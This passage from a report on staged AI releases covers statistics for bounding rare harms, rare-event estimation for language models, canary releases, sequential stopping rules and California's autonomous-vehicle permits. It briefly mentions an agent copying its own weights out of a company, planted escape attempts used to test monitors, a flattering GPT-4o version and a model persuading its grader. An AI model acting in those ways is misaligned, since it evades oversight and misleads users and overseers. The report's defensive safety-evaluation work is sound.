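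Statisticians allow for clustering with the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of uses in each cluster and ρ (rho) measures how alike the uses within a cluster are, from 0 to 1. Suppose the email agent's 60,000 sessions come from 600 users with 100 sessions each, and ρ is only 0.01. The design effect is 1.99, so the stage provides about as much information as 30,000 independent sessions, and the bound from a clean run doubles from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. With 6,000 users and ten sessions each, it would provide as much as about 55,000 independent sessions. The correction is approximate, but it is a good reason for the team to cap the number of sessions it counts from any one user.

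Missed incidents also weaken the bound, as with the email agent's grader. If the team detects a share *d* of all harms, a clean run of *n* uses supports a bound of 3/(*n* × *d*). Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the United States and an estimated total of 382, so about half are reported. Under-reporting is worse in drug safety, where *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating the analysis with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten. A clean stage has no observed cases to multiply, so the developer has to apply the correction to the bound instead, which becomes 30/*n* if only a tenth of the harms are detected.

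The records also need enough detail to distinguish one kind of failure from another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a real danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The email agent's log should distinguish an unwanted deletion from an unnecessary request for confirmation.

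### Counting commoner events

When a harm is too rare to count, a team can count a precursor, a more frequent event that tends to lead to the harm. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing that self-driving cars match human drivers takes 275 million miles of driving for deaths, 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. A hundred cars could drive 1.6 million miles in a month.

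Estimating harms from their precursors assumes that precursors lead to harms as often with the new system as with the old one. US drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A self-driving car that never had minor crashes but sometimes failed to detect pedestrians at night would have far fewer crashes per death, and its low crash count would make it look safe.

With the email agent, the team can measure how often the agent attempts an unauthorized deletion (the precursor) separately from how often an attempt succeeds (the harm). Suppose a software check is meant to block any deletion that the user hasn't confirmed. If the agent attempts no unauthorized deletion in 3,000 sessions, the rate of attempts is below 1 in 1,000. If the check blocks all 300 attempts that the team plants, fewer than 1 in 100 get through. Multiplying these two bounds puts the rate of actual unauthorized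 deletions below 1 in 100,000. This takes 3,300 trials instead of 300,000, and the team can be at least 90% confident that both bounds hold. The multiplication fails if the check is worse at blocking real attempts than planted ones, for example because a strangely worded email confuses both the agent and the check.

Near misses are also harder to judge than harms. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

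### Sampling where failures are likely

A team can also concentrate on the sessions most likely to go wrong, then weight the results by how common those sessions are. If bulk deletions make up 1% of email sessions, a random sample of 300,000 sessions contains only about 3,000 of them. The team could instead select 3,000 bulk-deletion sessions directly. If none goes wrong, the failure rate for bulk deletions is below 1 in 1,000, and because they are 1% of use, they add less than 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate. This saves work only if the team already has good evidence that the other 99% of sessions are safe. Otherwise it still needs about 300,000 ordinary sessions to limit their contribution to 1 in 100,000.

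Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's responses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) takes a single prompt and samples responses from a substitute distribution in which failures are more likely, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. A failure that the substitute makes 100 times as common counts one hundredth as much. The method assumes that the substitute covers every important kind of failure. If it rarely produces one kind, the estimate will usually omit that kind, then jump when a heavily weighted case appears.

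Searching for inputs that trigger a failure has a similar weakness. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), such searches often find nothing for the rarest harms and return an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign of safety. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) periodically compares partly written responses and continues more of those that look likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal representations. This avoids training a separate sampler.

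These methods can estimate how often a model fails on given prompts, but the developer also needs to know how often users will send similar prompts. The methods are therefore most useful before a stage opens, when applied to prompts sampled from the previous stage.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A single response is a poor measure of a prompt's danger, because a prompt that draws instructions for making a poison once in 200 tries will look safe on almost any one try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, instead measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. It then examines how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

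Their method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of prompts. In effect, −ln *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts elicits the behavior once in 10,000 tries and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. The factor is then three quarters, so the forecast is about 1 in 180 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 50 for the worst of 100,000.

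Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. But in their broader results for the worst prompt, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, and 34% of forecasts were too low. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, were too low 72% of the time.

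The forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the data and that later prompts come from the same population as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues checked the first assumption over at most a thousandfold increase in prompts. They did not test the second, and they note that real attackers will adapt to the model. The method could still be useful between stages with similar audiences. Before opening the next stage, the developer would run each of the current stage's prompts many times offline and forecast the next stage's worst case.

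### Building on safe operation so far

Developers usually know something about a system before anyone uses it, and a Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, estimate the chance that the next period of use will be free of mishaps, which is a more modest aim than bounding the harm rate for good. Let *P* be the prior probability that the system lacks the dangerous fault altogether, and *q* the failure rate if the fault is there. After *n* clean uses, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is:

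[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

Since nobody knows *q*, Bishop and colleagues assume the value of *q* that makes this probability lowest. This corresponds to a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. The answer then depends only on *P* and on the size of the next period relative to past use.

| Next period, relative to clean use so far | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
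|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 50% |
| As much again | 82% |
| Five times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

If a team is 82% sure that the email agent lacks a certain fault, 10,000 clean sessions justify another 10,000. A team that wants to go straight to a million must already be almost as sure as it hopes to become, and the clean sessions add almost nothing to its confidence. A growing user base also uses up the permitted sessions faster. If the number of users rises steadily, permission for five times the past use lasts only about 1.45 times as long as the past period.

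A strong prior can greatly reduce the testing needed. Bishop and colleagues cite an analysis of the RAND target in which 69 million miles without a death were enough, instead of 275 million. But the analyst had to be 90% confident before testing that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. Careful development can create such confidence when it isn't warranted. The control system of the first Ariane 5 rocket was carefully developed, yet it was certain to destroy the rocket.

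The method also requires that no mishap has occurred, that past uses are representative of future ones, and that neither the system nor its use changes. Staged releases usually break the last condition because each stage is meant to change how the system is used. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a way to apply earlier evidence to a new context, but the assessor must state how confident they are that the new context is at least as safe as the old one. Few developers could justify a high figure when moving from staff to outside users. Bishop and colleagues also doubt that anyone could claim a substantial chance of zero faults in a complex machine-learning system. Such a claim is more plausible for a simple safeguard around the system, such as the email agent's deletion check.

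### Which harms a stage can test

If a system's rate of harm is exactly at the limit, a stage just long enough to test that limit will cause about three harms on average, whatever the limit is. The developer should therefore decide before opening the stage whether it could accept three harms. Three recoverable deletions are acceptable given what the test would show, and a few thousand sessions are easy to collect, so even an early stage can test a limit of 1 in 1,000 for deletions. Three unauthorized bank transfers are acceptable only if the company can reverse or repay them. Testing a limit of 1 in 100,000 for transfers also takes 300,000 sessions, so the team should do it in a later stage, after using smaller stages to count attempted transfers and test the safeguards.

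Some harms would be intolerable even once, such as an agent copying its own weights out of the company or helping someone make a biological weapon. The shortcuts are least reliable for these harms, because nobody has seen enough cases to know how often a precursor leads to the harm, attackers change their methods, and a Bayesian argument would rest almost entirely on its prior. The developer has to rule these harms out before anyone, including its own staff, has access. It can show that the model lacks the capability, using red-team procedures that reliably find that capability in models that have it. Or it can remove the means, for example by running the agent on an isolated system.

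Civil aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, which no test programme could demonstrate. For design faults, Western regulators instead accept proof that the manufacturer followed demanding development practices. Bishop and colleagues consider the British nuclear regulator's approach more realistic because it also asks for independent checks, including statistical testing. A stage of an AI release can supply some of these checks, for instance by measuring how many planted escape attempts the monitors catch. But the developer needs a sufficient case for safety before the stage begins.

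## Stopping rules and rollback: lessons from software canary releases

Someone has to monitor each stage of a deployment and end it if it goes badly. Software companies do this routinely with canary releases, in which they route a small share of traffic to a new version and compare it with the old one before expanding the release. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze expects canary releases to prevent a quarter of its incidents.

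### How a canary release works

A typical canary release has four steps:

1. The company randomly assigns a small share of its users or requests, perhaps 5%, to the new version. The rest stay on the old one.
2. Both versions run at the same time, and monitoring software records the same measures for each, such as failed requests and response times.
3. An automatic check compares the two. If the new version is clearly worse, the company rolls it back, returning users to the old version.
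4. Otherwise the company sends the new version more traffic and repeats the check, until everyone has it.

The old and new versions have to run at the same time because usage changes. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, warns against switching everyone to the new version and comparing the results with those from before. If the switch happens on a Monday, the company will compare a working day with a weekend.

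The company also has to record each version's results separately. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the service's overall failure rate rises by one percentage point. Engineers could mistake that increase for ordinary variation.

Google advises engineers to check no more than about a dozen measures, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Extra measures cause more false alarms, and engineers who see too many ignore the check or switch it off. The first, smallest step should use the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes. Subtler measures can wait until more traffic makes them reliable.

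### An update that skipped the stages

A canary release protects users only from the changes that go through it. The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files describing new attack patterns, but it released these without staging to keep up with attackers.

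At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's count (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The files followed a template with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The 21st field accepted anything in the company's tests and in four earlier files, so Falcon did not read the missing value. The July file required a specific value in that field, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

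CrowdStrike had released the July file partly because the four earlier files had worked, but their success was no evidence about the 21st field because none of them had used it. A canary release would have provided much better evidence. Computers crashed soon after loading the file, so releasing it to 1% of the affected machines first would have revealed the fault after about 85,000 crashes instead of 8.5 million.

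Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online. CrowdStrike has since added canary testing for these files. After that test, it releases them to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each, and it lets customers choose when to receive them.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake by staging every new model but changing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), a safety filter or the list of available tools for everyone at once. Any of these changes can substantially alter the model's behaviour, so the release plan should list every kind of change that can reach users and assign each one a path through the stages. Urgent security fixes can have a faster path, since delay also leaves users exposed, but even an hour with 1% of users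 would catch a fault like CrowdStrike's.

### LinkedIn's rules for expanding

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), short for speed, quality and risk, describes how LinkedIn decided when to give a new feature to more users. The company was running more than 5,000 experiments a year at the time. Employees had been choosing their own sequences of steps, and in 2015 they used over 300 different ones. The average experiment had four steps of about six days each, and people spent nearly as long on a step with 5% of users as on one with 50%.

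A small stage protects users only if it can detect the harm or ends soon. Xu and colleagues give a counterexample to the belief that staying small is safer, a feature that lowers revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks would not detect the loss, but testing it on 50% for two days would. The smaller test would also lose more money, since 10% of users for 14 days is more exposure than 50% for two days.

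LinkedIn's new system releases a feature in two main phases. The feature first goes to 1%, 5%, 10% and then 25% of users, to limit risk. It then stays at 50% for at least a week, because two equal groups give the most precise comparison. Optional later steps test whether the servers can handle the load and whether the effect lasts.

For each possible next step, the system estimates this risk:

Risk = |δ| × *r* × *q*

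In simplified form, LinkedIn's risk formula is δ × *r* × *q*, where δ (delta) is the relative change in a measure among the users the feature affects, *r* is the share of users it affects, and *q* is the share of traffic in the next step. Suppose a feature cuts a measure by 4% among the half of users it affects. The risk is 0.2% at 10% of traffic and 0.5% at 25%. If LinkedIn tolerates a risk of 0.3%, the feature can go to 10% but not to 25%. The full formula sets minimum values for *r* and *q*, so that a very bad effect on a few people still counts as a large risk.

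Each day, the system chooses the largest step with a tolerable risk, blocks the feature if every step is too risky, or waits for more data. Xu and colleagues replayed this procedure on data from 484 past experiments. It brought 71% of them to the 50% step in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. At the 5% step, it advanced 58% of the features after one day, and a full week of data would have led to the same decision for all of them. The replay measured speed and consistency, but not how many harmful features got through.

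LinkedIn's error limits would be a poor model for a safety test. The company accepts up to a 20% chance of advancing a feature that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of blocking an acceptable one. If a step is still undecided after seven days, the system assumes there is no effect and recommends advancing, which is what Miles Brundage feared AI developers would do. Xu and colleagues justify the 20% limit by saying that LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. An AI developer that can't identify them quickly should reverse the two limits and hold the release when the evidence is unclear.

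### Netflix's tests for faulty versions

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix finds faults within seconds. Netflix randomly assigns some users to the new version of its app and others to the existing one. One of its measures is how long a title takes to start after someone presses play. The test compares the whole distribution of waiting times because the average could hide the most important changes. For example, the new version might be slightly faster for most people but much slower for those with bad connections.

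The test draws a confidence band around each version's distribution and updates both bands as data arrive. If the bands separate at any point, the test raises an alarm. If they become narrow enough to rule out any difference larger than a tolerance set in advance, the test ends and accepts the new version. The bands are wide enough to remain valid however often anyone checks them.

In one release, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything, and the test caught it in 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. These times depend on Netflix's heavy traffic and on measurements that arrive instantly. Lindon and colleagues note that the test takes longer for a rarely used device.

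Netflix developed the method because its developers kept repeating tests that were valid only when run once. Lindon and colleagues simulated this by comparing two identical versions 100 times, checking after every new pair of observations up to 5,000. Two standard tests, each with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, falsely found a difference in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons, while the new test found no differences.

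### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. That chance rises if a team checks five times and stops at the first significant result. If each check used entirely new data, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Since each check includes the data from earlier ones, the results tend to agree, and the probability for five equally spaced checks is about 14%.

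The probability of a false alarm keeps rising with more looks. In simulated tests of two identical versions, Zhou, Kroehl and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, found false alarms in 8% to 9% of tests with two looks, 12% to 13% with four and about 25% with twenty. McPherson calculated a probability of nearly 20% for ten looks and showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each look would bring the overall probability back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

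Early results are especially unstable. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. With 143 patients in each group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other 29, a significant difference (p = 0.042). By the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were much larger and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.21).

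### Boundaries for scheduled looks

Group-sequential methods set a stricter threshold at each look so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. At each look, the statistician divides the observed difference by its standard error to get a standardized difference, *Z*. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the two best-known boundaries. For look *k* of *K* equally spaced looks, they are:

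Pocock: stop if *Z* ≥ *c*

O'Brien-Fleming: stop if *Z* ≥ *c*√(*K*/*k*)

The constant *c* is different in each rule. For five looks and a two-sided test, it is about 2.41 for Pocock and 2.04 for O'Brien-Fleming. In terms of p-values, the trial stops if the result is below these thresholds:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
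| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early but requires stronger evidence at the end. The O'Brien-Fleming rule requires very strong evidence at first and ends close to the usual 5% significance threshold. It needs little extra data. In the largest-effect scenario that Zhou and colleagues examined, a test without interim looks needed 500 users per group, and a test with 20 looks needed at most 524.

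Both rules need equally spaced looks, which is inconvenient if reviewers fall behind or traffic is lower than planned. Alpha spending removes this restriction. The statistician specifies in advance how much of the 5% the team can use by the time it has collected a given share of the planned data. Under the rule 5% × *t*², for example, where *t* is that share, the team can use up to 1.25% by the halfway point. If it skips a look, it can use that portion at a later one.

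The false-alarm budget depends on the experiment's planned size. In simulations for Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 7% or 8% when experiments ran well past their planned size.

### A rule for continuous checking

A team that wants to check after every request can keep a running likelihood ratio between two possible rates of failure. Suppose the existing software fails on 1% of requests, and the team wants to detect a new version that fails on 2%. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each request:

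After a failure: 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2

After a success: 0.98 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.99

The team stops the release when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the highest chance of a false alarm the team will accept. If α is 5%, the score must reach 20. Five failures in the first 100 requests would leave the score at about 12, and a sixth would bring it to about 25, so the team would stop.

The rule limits false alarms because the score can't grow on average while the new version is no worse than the old one. Write *p* for the acceptable failure rate and *q* for the higher one. If the true rate is *p*, the average multiplier is:

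*p* × (*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

The score therefore starts at 1 and averages 1 after any number of requests. Suppose the team freezes the score as soon as it reaches 1/α. Freezing it is the same as multiplying it by 1 from then on, so the average stays at 1. Let *A* be the probability that the score has reached 1/α by a given request. Releases that have reached 1/α keep a score of at least 1/α, and the rest have scores of at least zero, so the average is at least *A* × (1/α). Since the average is 1, *A* × (1/α) ≤ 1, so *A* ≤ α.

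This limit holds however long the release continues and however often the team checks the results. It also holds if the true rate is below *p*, because the average multiplier is then below 1. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, compare the score to the wealth of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at fair odds. A gambler can't expect to get rich from fair bets, so getting rich is evidence that the odds were wrong.

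The general result is Ville's inequality. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that the inequality doesn't justify changing the later experiment or the way of calculating the score. The team has to fix *p*, *q* and α before seeing any results.

A poor choice of *q* can make the rule miss a real problem, though it doesn't increase false alarms. With the numbers above, a version that fails on 1.2% of requests will usually not trigger the rule, because the successes reduce the score faster than the failures raise it. The team can guard against this by averaging several scores, each with a different *q*. The average also starts at 1 and keeps the same limit on false alarms.

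A canary release can use the same rule to compare two versions. If they receive equal traffic and fail at the same rate, each failure is equally likely to come from either one. If the new version fails twice as often, each failure has a two-thirds chance of coming from it. Each failure of the new version therefore multiplies the score by 4/3, and each failure of the old one multiplies it by 2/3. An outage that hits both versions equally doesn't bias the comparison. Lindon and colleagues suggest a test of this kind for long canary releases in which use varies over time.

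The best method depends mainly on how results arrive and whether the team knows how much data it will collect.

| Method | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | A few scheduled looks, where early warning is important | Needs stronger evidence at the end |
| O'Brien-Fleming | A few scheduled looks, where stopping early needs overwhelming evidence | Slow to react to early harm |
| Alpha spending | Looks at irregular times, with a known maximum amount of data | More false alarms if the stage outgrows its plan |
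| Likelihood ratio | Continuous checks, or no known maximum | Less likely to detect a real difference from the same data |

Spotify receives its data in daily batches and uses alpha spending. In its simulations of a moderate real effect, alpha spending detected the effect about 90% of the time when the planned sample size was right, compared with 67% to 77% for methods that allow continuous checking. An AI developer whose reviewers return verdicts once a day could also use alpha spending, but severe harms justify a rule that can stop the release after any single event.

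All these methods assume that the team has accounted for repeated use by the same person. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* reports that standard sequential tests can raise too many false alarms when each user contributes several observations. One simple remedy is to count only each user's first bad session and compare the number of affected users in each group.

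### Stopping for harm, futility and success

Clinical trials also stop early for success, as well as for harm. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of surgical clot removal after a stroke, in which investigators planned to recruit 690 patients. They stopped recruiting after 174 had completed follow-up, because the benefit had already passed the boundary for that interim analysis.

A trial stops for futility when it is unlikely to achieve its aim. Another stroke trial, which tested intensive blood sugar control, stopped after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. About 21% of patients in each group had a good outcome, and enrolling the rest was very unlikely to change the conclusion. The success criterion for the email agent's 60,000-session stage allows one bad session, so a second makes success impossible. Ending the stage at that point would spare users further risk, though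 the team may have a good reason to keep collecting data.

Futility rules can also end a stage too soon. Zhou and colleagues simulated experiments that could stop for futility at any of 20 looks under an informal rule. The experiments detected a real effect only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 80%. A developer testing for harm under such a rule could wrongly conclude that there was none.

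Stopping for harm usually needs less evidence than stopping for success. The protocol for a COVID-19 trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, uses a Pocock boundary for serious adverse events and an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary for benefit. A quarter of the way through, the threshold for harm is a standardized difference of 2.37, which chance alone would exceed about once in 110 trials, compared with 4.33 for benefit, which chance would exceed about once in 130,000. The investigators explain that their study does not aim to prove definitive harm.

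The trigger for harm should also be more sensitive, because pausing a safe AI system makes users wait a few more days for an upgrade, while continuing with a dangerous one gets people hurt. If the trigger is too sensitive, though, staff will see many false alarms and take the real one less seriously. A developer could accept a 10% chance of a false alarm for recoverable errors, and pause after a single severe one.

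A stage that hasn't triggered the stopping rule hasn't necessarily passed, because the success criterion requires evidence that the new version is acceptable. The likelihood ratio can test this criterion too, with *p* as the highest acceptable rate of bad sessions and *q* as a lower rate. If *q* is zero, each clean session multiplies the score by 1/(1 − *p*), and one bad session reduces it to zero. The score reaches 20 after about 3/*p* clean sessions, which is the rule of three. With *q* slightly above zero, the release could still pass after an occasional bad session, but the test would take longer.

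Ciolino and colleagues advise monitoring committees to treat statistical boundaries as guidelines and to consider all the evidence. That is reasonable for an independent committee, but a developer that monitors its own release has a commercial interest in continuing. The developer should therefore treat the boundary for harm as binding and use its judgment only to stop sooner.

### What changes with AI

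Monitoring software can count the error codes a web server returns when pages fail to load, but it records a successful request when a language model gives dangerous medical advice. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 also gave users prompt, complete answers. The developer therefore has to have a model or a person grade the content of sessions from both the old and new versions, and test the grader on planted cases. Grading a random sample costs less but takes longer, since a team that grades one session in 20 will need about 20 times as many sessions to see the same number of harms. Signs such as users clicking "undo" are available instantly and can give an early warning, but they miss any harm the user doesn't notice.

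Grading also takes time. Suppose human reviewers need two days to confirm a suspicious session and the new email agent handles 5,000 sessions a day. By the time they confirm an event that should stop the release, the agent will have handled another 10,000 sessions. The developer can cap daily traffic based on how much harm it could accept during the delay. For severe harms, it can let the automatic grader pause the release and have people decide whether to restart it.

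A simultaneous comparison helps with grading errors if the grader makes them equally often for both versions. It may not, because the new model might describe its actions more confidently, for instance, and so persuade the grader that the user had approved a deletion. Planted cases should therefore include sessions in the style of each version. A stopping rule is no use against a harm that neither the grader nor the reviewers can recognize.

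Harm may also appear long after the session that caused it. Google advises engineers to run a canary release for at least as long as one unit of work takes, which for an AI agent could be several days. If a harm takes four weeks to appear and traffic doubles every week, then after eight weeks only about one session in 17 is old enough for the harm to have appeared. The team can wait a fixed period before counting a session as clean, and hold traffic steady until enough sessions have passed that point. To detect slower effects, such as loss of skill or emotional dependence, it can keep some users off the new feature, as LinkedIn sometimes does with about 5% of users for over a month. A stage cannot practically last long enough to reveal harms that take years to appear.

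Random assignment works best when one person's version doesn't affect anyone else, but people with different versions often interact. Google describes how one version can affect the other's results even with a single user, when a response from the new version changes the user's next request, which then goes to the old version. Assigning each user to one version, instead of assigning each request separately, prevents this. With an email agent, however, one employee's new version might send a false meeting time to a colleague, whose old version then cancels a flight. The harm would appear in the old version's record and make the new one look better.

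The developer can reduce this spillover by assigning each company to a single version. But colleagues' sessions resemble one another, so the stage will need more of them to give the same amount of information. Google also recommends checking metrics against absolute limits, because a bad canary can harm both groups and leave no difference between them. Neither remedy covers effects on the wider public, such as the spread of a published attack.

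Finally, returning users to the old version doesn't undo what the new one has done. Rollback stops the email agent from sending more messages, but recipients have already read the earlier ones. Stopping the agent halfway through a task can also do harm, for example if it has cancelled a hotel booking but not yet made the new one. The old version takes over a mailbox that the new one has rearranged, and may misread it.

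Before the stage opens, the developer has to prepare to undo or limit the effects of the AI's actions. It can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, move deleted files to a recoverable folder and cap payments at an amount it is willing to repay. It can also log every action so that staff can reverse what is reversible and tell the people affected. It should rehearse the rollback on test accounts, including what happens to unfinished tasks.

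Developers should also follow up after stopping a release. When investigators halted a trial of the Alzheimer's drug atabecestat because of signs of liver damage, they ended dosing immediately but monitored the participants for six more months. An AI developer could similarly keep reviewing the accounts that used a withdrawn agent. But some actions, such as sending a user's medical records to a stranger, can't be remedied. A stopping rule can only prevent further cases, so the developer needs a safeguard that blocks such actions or requires the user's approval.

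## Outside permission to advance: lessons from autonomous vehicle permits

A developer that monitors its own release can ignore its own stopping rule, but a company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs the state's permission to enter each stage. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver at the wheel who can take over, testing without one, and public deployment. The DMV announced its current rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They require 50,000 test miles per stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Carrier Management (2025) reported the same minimums when the state proposed the revision a year earlier.

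### The three permits

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* set out the following sequence for a car designed to need no driver.

| Stage | What the company must do first | What it reports, besides crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Test the car in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads, and show that it can pay $5 million in damages | Monthly: miles, hard braking, and failures that made the driver take over |
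| Testing without a driver | Complete 50,000 miles with safety drivers (500,000 for heavy trucks), and set up remote support and a plan for emergency services | Monthly: miles, hard braking, and cars stuck in a traffic lane |
| Public deployment | Complete another 50,000 miles without a driver (500,000 for heavy trucks) | Quarterly: miles, and cars stuck in a traffic lane |

At every stage the company also describes its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of injury. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the company must explain how its evidence supports the argument but need not submit all the evidence, because it may be too technical and bulky. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis,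 points out that the rules never define "unreasonable risk".

To carry the public, a robotaxi company needs a permit from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees commercial passenger services. The commission issues pilot permits for free rides and deployment permits for paid ones, and it can suspend them regardless of what the DMV does. Covington notes that the 2026 revision left the commission's requirements unchanged.

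The DMV can suspend any permit it has issued. It can also cut the number of cars, shrink the area, shorten the hours or require a safety driver again, which in effect moves the release back a stage. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days' before suspending a deployment permit, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard". The testing rules define this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until investigators finish. The DMV can therefore stop the cars before establishing the cause of a problem, and filing an appeal doesn't lift an immediate suspension.

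The conditions for restarting are looser. The company must satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the problem, but the rules set no minimum mileage for testing the repair.

### What 50,000 miles can show

The mileage minimums set how much driving each stage requires, but not what results count as success. A company that has several crashes in its 50,000 miles still meets the requirement, just as a company with none does. The DMV can still refuse the permit, but no rule sets a maximum number of crashes.

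Fifty thousand miles is also too short a distance to test the outcomes people care about most. At the national rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 0.1 reported crashes over that distance. A car that crashed ten times as often would have a 39% chance of finishing the stage without a reported crash. Heavy trucks must complete a million miles before deployment, 200,000 of them in California, but this is still less than the 1.6 million crash-free miles that the RAND study required for reported crashes. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says that California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles, and cites the RAND result against such a requirement.

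Crash counts from miles with a safety driver also understate the car's faults, because a good driver prevents crashes the car would otherwise have caused. Testers at this stage therefore have to measure how often the driver needed to step in.

The minimum is more useful as a check for common faults. If a failure never occurs in 50,000 miles, its rate is probably below one in 17,000 miles, which is a useful limit for faults like stopping in traffic or confusing fire crews. The miles must also cover all the conditions the company intends to drive in, but the rules don't say how to divide them, so a company could drive 49,000 miles in sunshine and 1,000 in rain.

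### Why California dropped disengagement counts

From 2014, California measured the need for intervention by requiring companies to report disengagements, times when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) contains the last annual figures under this system, which cover more than 9 million test miles. The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

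Disengagements, the times a driver took over from the car, were easy to count, but the count depended on the driver's caution as well as the car's ability. Suppose one company's drivers take over 50 times in 100,000 miles and prevent five crashes, while another's take over ten times in the same distance and prevent eight. The second company looks five times better by disengagements, even though its cars come close to crashing more often. Its drivers may have waited longer before taking over. A company could also lower its count by choosing easier roads, and if it expected the public to rank it by disengagements, it had a reason to discourage precautionary takeovers.

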